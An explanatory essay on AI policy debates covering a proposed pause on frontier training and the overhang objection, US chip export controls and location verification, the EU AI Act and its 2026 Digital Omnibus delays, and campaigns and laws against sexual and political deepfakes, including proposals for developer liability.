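Elmore would accept even a century-long pause. Docker objected that people might need advanced AI during that time to deal with pandemics or climate change. She answered that rushing to build AGI would be more dangerous than either. That is plausible if the chance of the worst outcomes is 20 to 40%, as she had estimated, but much less clear if it is 5%, the survey's median.

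### Would a pause cause a sudden jump?

Docker's main objection was overhang. Elmore replied that chips wouldn't keep improving at the same rate once frontier training stopped. She argued that data centres are the main customers, that manufacturers wouldn't stockpile chips nobody was buying, and that many engineers would find other jobs. Docker suggested that gamers and cryptocurrency miners would still want chips, but Elmore doubted that they could replace so much demand.

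She also cited Jeffrey Heninger's study for AI Impacts, *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which something external stopped a technology, its main input kept improving, and progress then caught up quickly. He found no good examples. The closest was the land speed record, which hardly moved between 1939 and 1963. The Second World War interrupted record attempts but sped up the development of jet engines. Once private buyers could get these engines, drivers broke the record repeatedly for two years but did not quite return to the old trend.

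In the online discussion of the study *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a reader proposed warships as a counterexample. The Washington Naval Treaty limited them between the world wars, and the United States then built an enormous fleet. Heninger checked and found something like an overhang for the US navy, and perhaps for Italy's, but not for other great powers. He didn't trust the data, however, and a country at war builds ships whether or not a treaty limited it earlier.

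Elmore reported the study correctly, but the study is fairly weak evidence. External pauses that later end are rare, so there were few chances to find an overhang. Heninger still considers one plausible for AI, though not the most likely result. His speed-record example suggests that an overhang is more likely when the underlying technology keeps improving during the pause. Racing cars were a tiny part of the market for jet engines, so engines improved regardless of what happened to racing.

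AI companies buy a much larger share of advanced chips, which helps Elmore's argument. But they also need chips to run models, and Sastry and colleagues say that serving all of a model's users generally takes many times more compute than training it. A pause on training alone would leave most of their demand for chips in place. Companies could keep buying chips for their existing products, then use them for training when the pause ended. A pause that also limited chip production would reduce this risk, but at a much higher economic cost.

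Docker raised a separate worry that people would keep improving algorithms for other purposes. Elmore said she wasn't an expert on this. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) offers her some support, since researchers need compute to test new algorithms. But it also estimates that even strict compute limits would have allowed about half of the innovations it examined.

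Her best reply is that a pause also gives people time to pass laws and make AI safer. If the pause lasted until they knew how to control the next models, a jump in capability would be less frightening. She accepts that overhang is a reason to start early. A pause that began just short of a dangerous model might fail, because a small improvement in algorithms could be enough for someone to build one.

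### Safety research, "surgical" pauses and China

Docker pointed out that many safety researchers believe they need the most advanced models to test their methods. Elmore found it suspicious that this belief makes their employers billions of dollars. She added that researchers don't yet understand even the smallest models, so they could start there. Docker answered that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had spent years on theory without large models and was disappointed with some of the results. Elmore blamed the disappointing results partly on a small group working in isolation.

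Elmore is right that researchers still have plenty to learn from older models. However, some dangerous behaviour may appear only in more capable ones, and a long pause would keep researchers from studying it directly. She suggests that if everything else failed, an international project could build the next model purely for safety research.

A "surgical" pause would avoid the problem by letting companies continue until tests showed that a model was dangerous. Docker asked why anyone should stop sooner. Elmore compared waiting for a failed test to clearing a minefield by walking through it. Nobody knows how close the dangerous model is, the tests might miss it, and stopping at the last moment leaves no margin of safety if someone cheats. She also asked what a company would do differently after a failed test, and Docker agreed that no one knew. This is a strong argument for a margin, though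 it doesn't establish how large the margin should be.

Docker then asked what would happen if the United States paused and China didn't. Elmore said she would pause anyway. If your neighbour is building a bomb that might blow up in his face, she said, building one yourself doesn't make you safer. She also doubted that China's government was as keen to race as Americans assume, and thought that the country in the lead should stop first.

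Her answer works if superintelligence would be equally disastrous whoever built it. Docker raised the possibility that an American company might be more likely to build it safely and could then prevent a Chinese superintelligence. Elmore dismissed this as the kind of justification that had started the race. That may be true, but it doesn't show that Docker's argument is wrong. Crivello thought China might well cooperate, but if it didn't, the United States could build off switches into the chips it exported or refuse to sell China any.

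### Chip controls since 2024

American policy soon moved away from both guests' positions. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, which ended the reporting threshold. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in the Federal Register, sets out the new priority of American leadership in AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a further order in June 2026 directs agencies to work with companies on protecting computer systems and to assess how advanced models could be used in cyberattacks and defence.

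Work on hardware has focused on locating chips rather than switching them off. A server at a known location can determine roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Because the signal cannot travel faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips. These checks can reveal smuggling, but not what a chip is computing. In August 2025, Nvidia publicly opposed off switches, arguing that hackers would exploit them.

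The United States has also kept restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that buyers were already smuggling chips or renting them through cloud companies, and warned that the controls would encourage China to build its own supply chain. The Chinese company Huawei already makes its own AI chips, called Ascend.

These controls rely on the choke points Crivello identified, but their purpose is to keep China behind. American companies can still buy as many chips as they can afford. The controls may also make a global pause harder to enforce later, because an off switch in Nvidia's chips would not affect a data centre full of Huawei chips.

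## The EU AI Act and the campaign against deepfakes

Biden's reporting threshold lasted less than fifteen months, because a president can revoke an executive order without Congress. The European Union set its own compute threshold in a statute, the AI Act, which is much harder to undo.

### How the Act became law

Negotiators for the EU's institutions settled the text of the AI Act in December 2023. The member states' ambassadors endorsed it unanimously on 2 February 2024, and the European Parliament approved it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46. The Council of the EU, where national governments vote, still had to adopt the Act, although headlines such as DW's *European Parliament gives final approval to landmark AI law* (2024) made Parliament's vote sound like the end of the process. The Council adopted it on 21 May, a step that Sidley's *One Step Closer* (2024) describes as the last legislative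 stage. According to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties have begun in stages since.

### What the Act requires

The final text still sorted AI systems by use, as Brakel had described on the podcast. *Here's what's in the EU AI Act, which just got approved* (Meyer, 2024) lists the banned practices, including exploiting people's age or disability, scraping photos of faces to build recognition databases, and inferring the emotions of workers or students. The high-risk uses also include visa decisions and law enforcement. Companies have to document high-risk systems, make them accurate and secure, and ensure that people oversee them.

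Developers of general-purpose AI models have separate duties. They must document their models for regulators, publish a summary of the training content and follow EU copyright law. They must also tell companies that build on a model what it can and can't do, information the hospital in Brakel's example would have needed. Developers of fully open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless the models are extremely powerful.

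The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The model's developer must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents.

The AI Office, a new body within the European Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose models. According to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, it can demand access to a model, order the developer to evaluate it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Fines for banned practices can reach 7% of turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher.

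FLI kept working on the Act after the December deal. In February 2024, it released the AI Act Explorer, a website for searching the law's roughly 280 pages. The site now includes the 2026 amendments. In March, FLI's policy team published recommendations to the next European Commission on putting the Act into practice. FLI welcomed Parliament's vote on the condition that implementation would be thoughtful and effective. It also passed on a plea from Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two lawmakers who led the Act through Parliament, to staff the AI Office with AI "Oppenheimers". The office does need staff who understand frontier models if it is to make good use of its right to inspect them.

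### The digital-rights objection

EDRi (2024), a network of European digital-rights groups, thought the law did too little to protect human rights, especially those of migrants. The limits of the Act's bans give some grounds for this view. Police may not use live facial recognition in public, except to look for missing people or suspects in serious crimes, or to deal with an imminent terrorist threat. The ban on inferring emotions covers workplaces and schools but not border posts.

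Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, defended the Act as a law based on democratic values that would let Europe "set the tone worldwide". This may be true, but it doesn't address the exceptions. A better defense is that many uses that aren't banned still count as high-risk, so border officials would at least need documented systems and human oversight. That defense weakened in 2026, when the EU postponed those duties.

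### What applies in December 2026

The postponement came in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish the technical standards companies will use to comply.

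| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Eight original bans | February 2025 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose AI models | August 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI, and disclosing deepfakes | August 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output (systems already on the market before August 2026) | 2 December 2026 |
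| High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software | 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) |
| High-risk duties for AI inside products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) |

The amendments also simplify paperwork for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and give the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The EU therefore now has more power over frontier developers, but a company that uses AI to reject job applicants still has very few duties under the Act.

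### Revanur on disclosure and human oversight

Sneha Revanur, the founder of the student movement Encode Justice, discussed several of these issues with Docker in the Future of Life Institute's *Sneha Revanur on the Social Effects of AI* (2024). They also talked about AI ethics, which mostly deals with present harms such as bias, and AI safety, which mostly deals with the risk of losing control of advanced systems. The two camps often compete for attention, but Revanur thinks the divide between them is illusory.

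The AI Act gives her some support, because it covers both biased hiring software and the systemic risks of frontier models. But the omnibus postponed the rules that protect job applicants and left the frontier rules in place, which should bother an AI ethicist much more than someone worried about superintelligence.

Revanur also wants to keep humans in the loop, with a person checking an AI system's decision before it takes effect. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but not until the end of 2027 at the earliest. Even then, somebody who approves hundreds of AI recommendations a day may stop checking them carefully.

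Revanur's demand that AI systems identify themselves as AI is already law in the EU. Companies must design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless it is obvious. Anyone who publishes a deepfake professionally must disclose that it is artificial, with lighter rules for art and satire. The makers of generative AI must also mark its output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. This rule does less for the public than Revanur's demand would, because people won't notice the mark unless a platform detects it and shows them a label.

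Disclosure rules work best on people willing to follow them. Revanur and Docker also talked about elections, where the fake Biden calls in NewHampshire, which told Democrats to "save" their vote for November, illustrate the problem. A caller who wants to trick voters won't admit that the voice is fake. Automatic marks are more promising because the software adds them whether or not the user wants them. However, *Combatting deepfakes* (Miotti and Wasil, 2024) cites Harvard research showing that a determined attacker can remove watermarks.

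Labels do even less about sexual deepfakes, because the harm to the woman in the video doesn't depend on anyone believing it's real. Tsalidis (2024) points out in *Disrupting the Deepfake Pipeline in Europe* that most people who watch these videos already know they are fake.

### The campaign to ban deepfakes

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) and its partners launched the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes in February 2024. FLI's *Combatting Deepfakes* lists a coalition that includes the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women, Encode Justice, and Control AI, a group that campaigns against risks from advanced AI. The coalition argued that governments had to ban deepfakes at every stage of production and distribution.

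FLI and Control AI also promoted a related open letter, which had over 850 signatories by 23 February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Stakeholders Call to Outlaw Deepfakes* (2024). According to Silicon UK's *Open Letter Urges AI Deepfake Regulation*, the letter calls for governments to criminalise all deepfake child pornography, even of fictional children, and punish anyone who knowingly creates or spreads harmful deepfakes. It also calls for software developers and distributors to be required to prevent their products from making harmful deepfakes, and to be liable if their precautions are inadequate.

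The campaign also covers fraud and political disinformation, but the usual estimates are that at least 95% of deepfakes are sexual and that 99% of the people in them are women or girls. Christian Nunes, then president of the National Organization for Women, discussed this with FLI's president, Max Tegmark, in the podcast's May 2024 episode on deepfakes. They spent about six minutes on how to protect ordinary victims, who get far less help than celebrities. When fake images of Taylor Swift spread in January 2024, senators introduced a bill in response that same month.

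### Who would be liable for one image

In October 2023, more than 30 girls at a high school in New Jersey learned that male classmates had made sexual deepfakes of them. Miotti and Wasil report that the victims didn't know which boys had done it or whether the images still existed.

A deepfake nude starts with a developer training an image generator on a huge collection of pictures. Someone else adapts the model to produce nudity and offers it as an app, which may run on computers rented from a cloud company. A boy uploads a photo of a classmate, gets a fake nude in under 30 seconds, and posts it on a social media platform.

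The boy is the most obvious person to hold liable, but victims often can't identify who made an image. *Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) adds that the people who make these images usually can't afford to pay damages. Suing the platform is also difficult, because Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

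Miotti and Wasil, who both worked at Control AI, therefore want liability to reach further back:

- The developer would be negligent if it didn't take reasonable steps, such as removing illegal images from the training data and making the model refuse requests for sexual deepfakes.
- The app and the cloud company would have to look for abusive customers and cut them off, much as banks have to watch for money laundering.

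As with compute governance, the idea is to regulate the few companies at the start of the supply chain, because billions of people could make a deepfake.

The Future of Life Institute's *Amending Deepfake Legislative Proposals* (2024) turned the idea into amendments to bills in Congress. One would let a victim sue the developer or provider of the AI system used to make the image if the company had intentionally or negligently failed to take reasonable precautions. Another would change a bill that set minimum damages of $50,000 per violation. FLI feared that releasing an app would count as a single violation regardless of how many people it harmed, so it proposed $50,000 per victim. For an app used against 30 girls, the minimum would rise from $50,000 to $1.5 million.

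FLI's proposed wording is sometimes less careful. Its amendment to the NO FAKES Act, a bill giving people rights over digital copies of their face and voice, would cover any AI system that can make unauthorised copies "without extraordinary effort". It doesn't mention negligence, so a developer that took every reasonable precaution could still be liable if a user found an easy way around them. The negligence rule is better because it gives developers a clear reason to take precautions.

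Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues think American courts could hold developers liable without any new law, by treating an image generator without safeguards as a defective product, like a car with bad brakes. This approach might work for sexual deepfakes, which have an obvious victim. It would be harder to apply to political ones, since the main harm is to the public and it isn't clear who could sue.

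Tsalidis, who wrote her analysis for FLI, hoped to use the EU's directive on violence against women. The draft made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes without consent if this was likely to cause serious harm, or to aid or abet someone who did. On the broadest reading, she argued, this would make AI developers criminally liable. But aiding a crime usually requires intent. A company that advertises its app's ability to undress people fits that description fairly well, while a company whose general image model someone else has misused mostly doesn't. Tsalidis also acknowledged that some member states don't hold corporations criminally liable. The EU adopted the directive in May 2024, and member states have until June 2027 to write it into national law.

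### Free speech and open source

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) opposes the NO FAKES Act because it expects platforms to remove satire and other lawful speech whenever somebody complains. A platform would risk a lawsuit by keeping a lawful video up, but would lose almost nothing by taking it down.

Miotti and Wasil reply that copyright and defamation law already restrict speech, with exceptions such as parody, and that deepfake laws could have similar exceptions. These would help a satirist who is taken to court, but would do less for one whose video a platform had already deleted as a precaution, or whose image generator blocked all pictures of politicians. The objection is strong against broad laws on political deepfakes but weak against laws on sexual ones, because hardly any legitimate commentary requires a fake nude of a real person.

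Developers can monitor a model that people use through a website, but once they release it as open-source software, anyone with enough skill can remove the safeguards. Miotti and Wasil want companies to provide access through services they can monitor and withdraw, which would rule out releasing capable image models for download. That would be a major loss, since open release lets outsiders inspect and improve software.

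Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues prefer a compromise in which developers can release a model if the licence forbids removing its safeguards. Some people would break the licence, but the work of removing the safeguards would deter most casual users, including many teenagers. But teenagers don't have to do that work themselves, because one programmer can do it and build an app that anyone can use. The compromise therefore also needs strict liability for such apps or a ban on them.

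### Laws passed since 2024

When the campaign began, the United States had no federal law aimed at deepfakes. In 2025, Congress passed the Take It Down Act. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Prosecutors could charge the boy who posted the image, but the act places no new duties on the app, the cloud company or the model's developer. Critics worry that the law could lead to monitoring of encrypted messages, according to The Digital Insider's *NO FAKES Act*.

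Many Americans would go further. In a March 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, 67% thought that a model's developer should be legally responsible for what the model does, and 16% disagreed. The question didn't mention any drawbacks, so support for an actual bill might be lower. *US House of Representatives call for legal liability on Deepfakes* (Cumming, 2024) quotes a Republican and a Democrat who wanted developers to be liable. But progress has been slow, and senators introduced another version of the NO FAKES Act in May 2026, according to *Navigating AI Liability Under the Revised NO FAKES Act* (Fenwick, 2026).

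In August 2025, 47 state attorneys general urged search engines and payment companies to do more against sexual deepfakes (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Urges Tech Companies To Stop The Spread Of Deepfake*, 2025). This approach is sensible because an app that people can't find or pay for will struggle to stay in business.

The EU has come closest to what the campaign wanted. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned selling or using AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. A company that breaks the ban risks the Act's highest fines (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The ban also affects general image generators, because providers need adequate safeguards before they can offer a system in the EU. Examples include safe prompt design and abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification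 apps takes effect*).

The ban is only a few days old, so nobody knows how strictly regulators will enforce it. From the campaign's point of view, it has at least two gaps. The Act distinguishes AI systems from the models inside them, so a developer that only publishes a model may not be covered. The fines also go to the authorities, while FLI's American proposals would have let victims sue for damages. INHOPE's *Unifying voices worldwide no to nudify* calls on every country to outlaw even the development and possession of nudifying tools within two years, with exemptions for legitimate uses.
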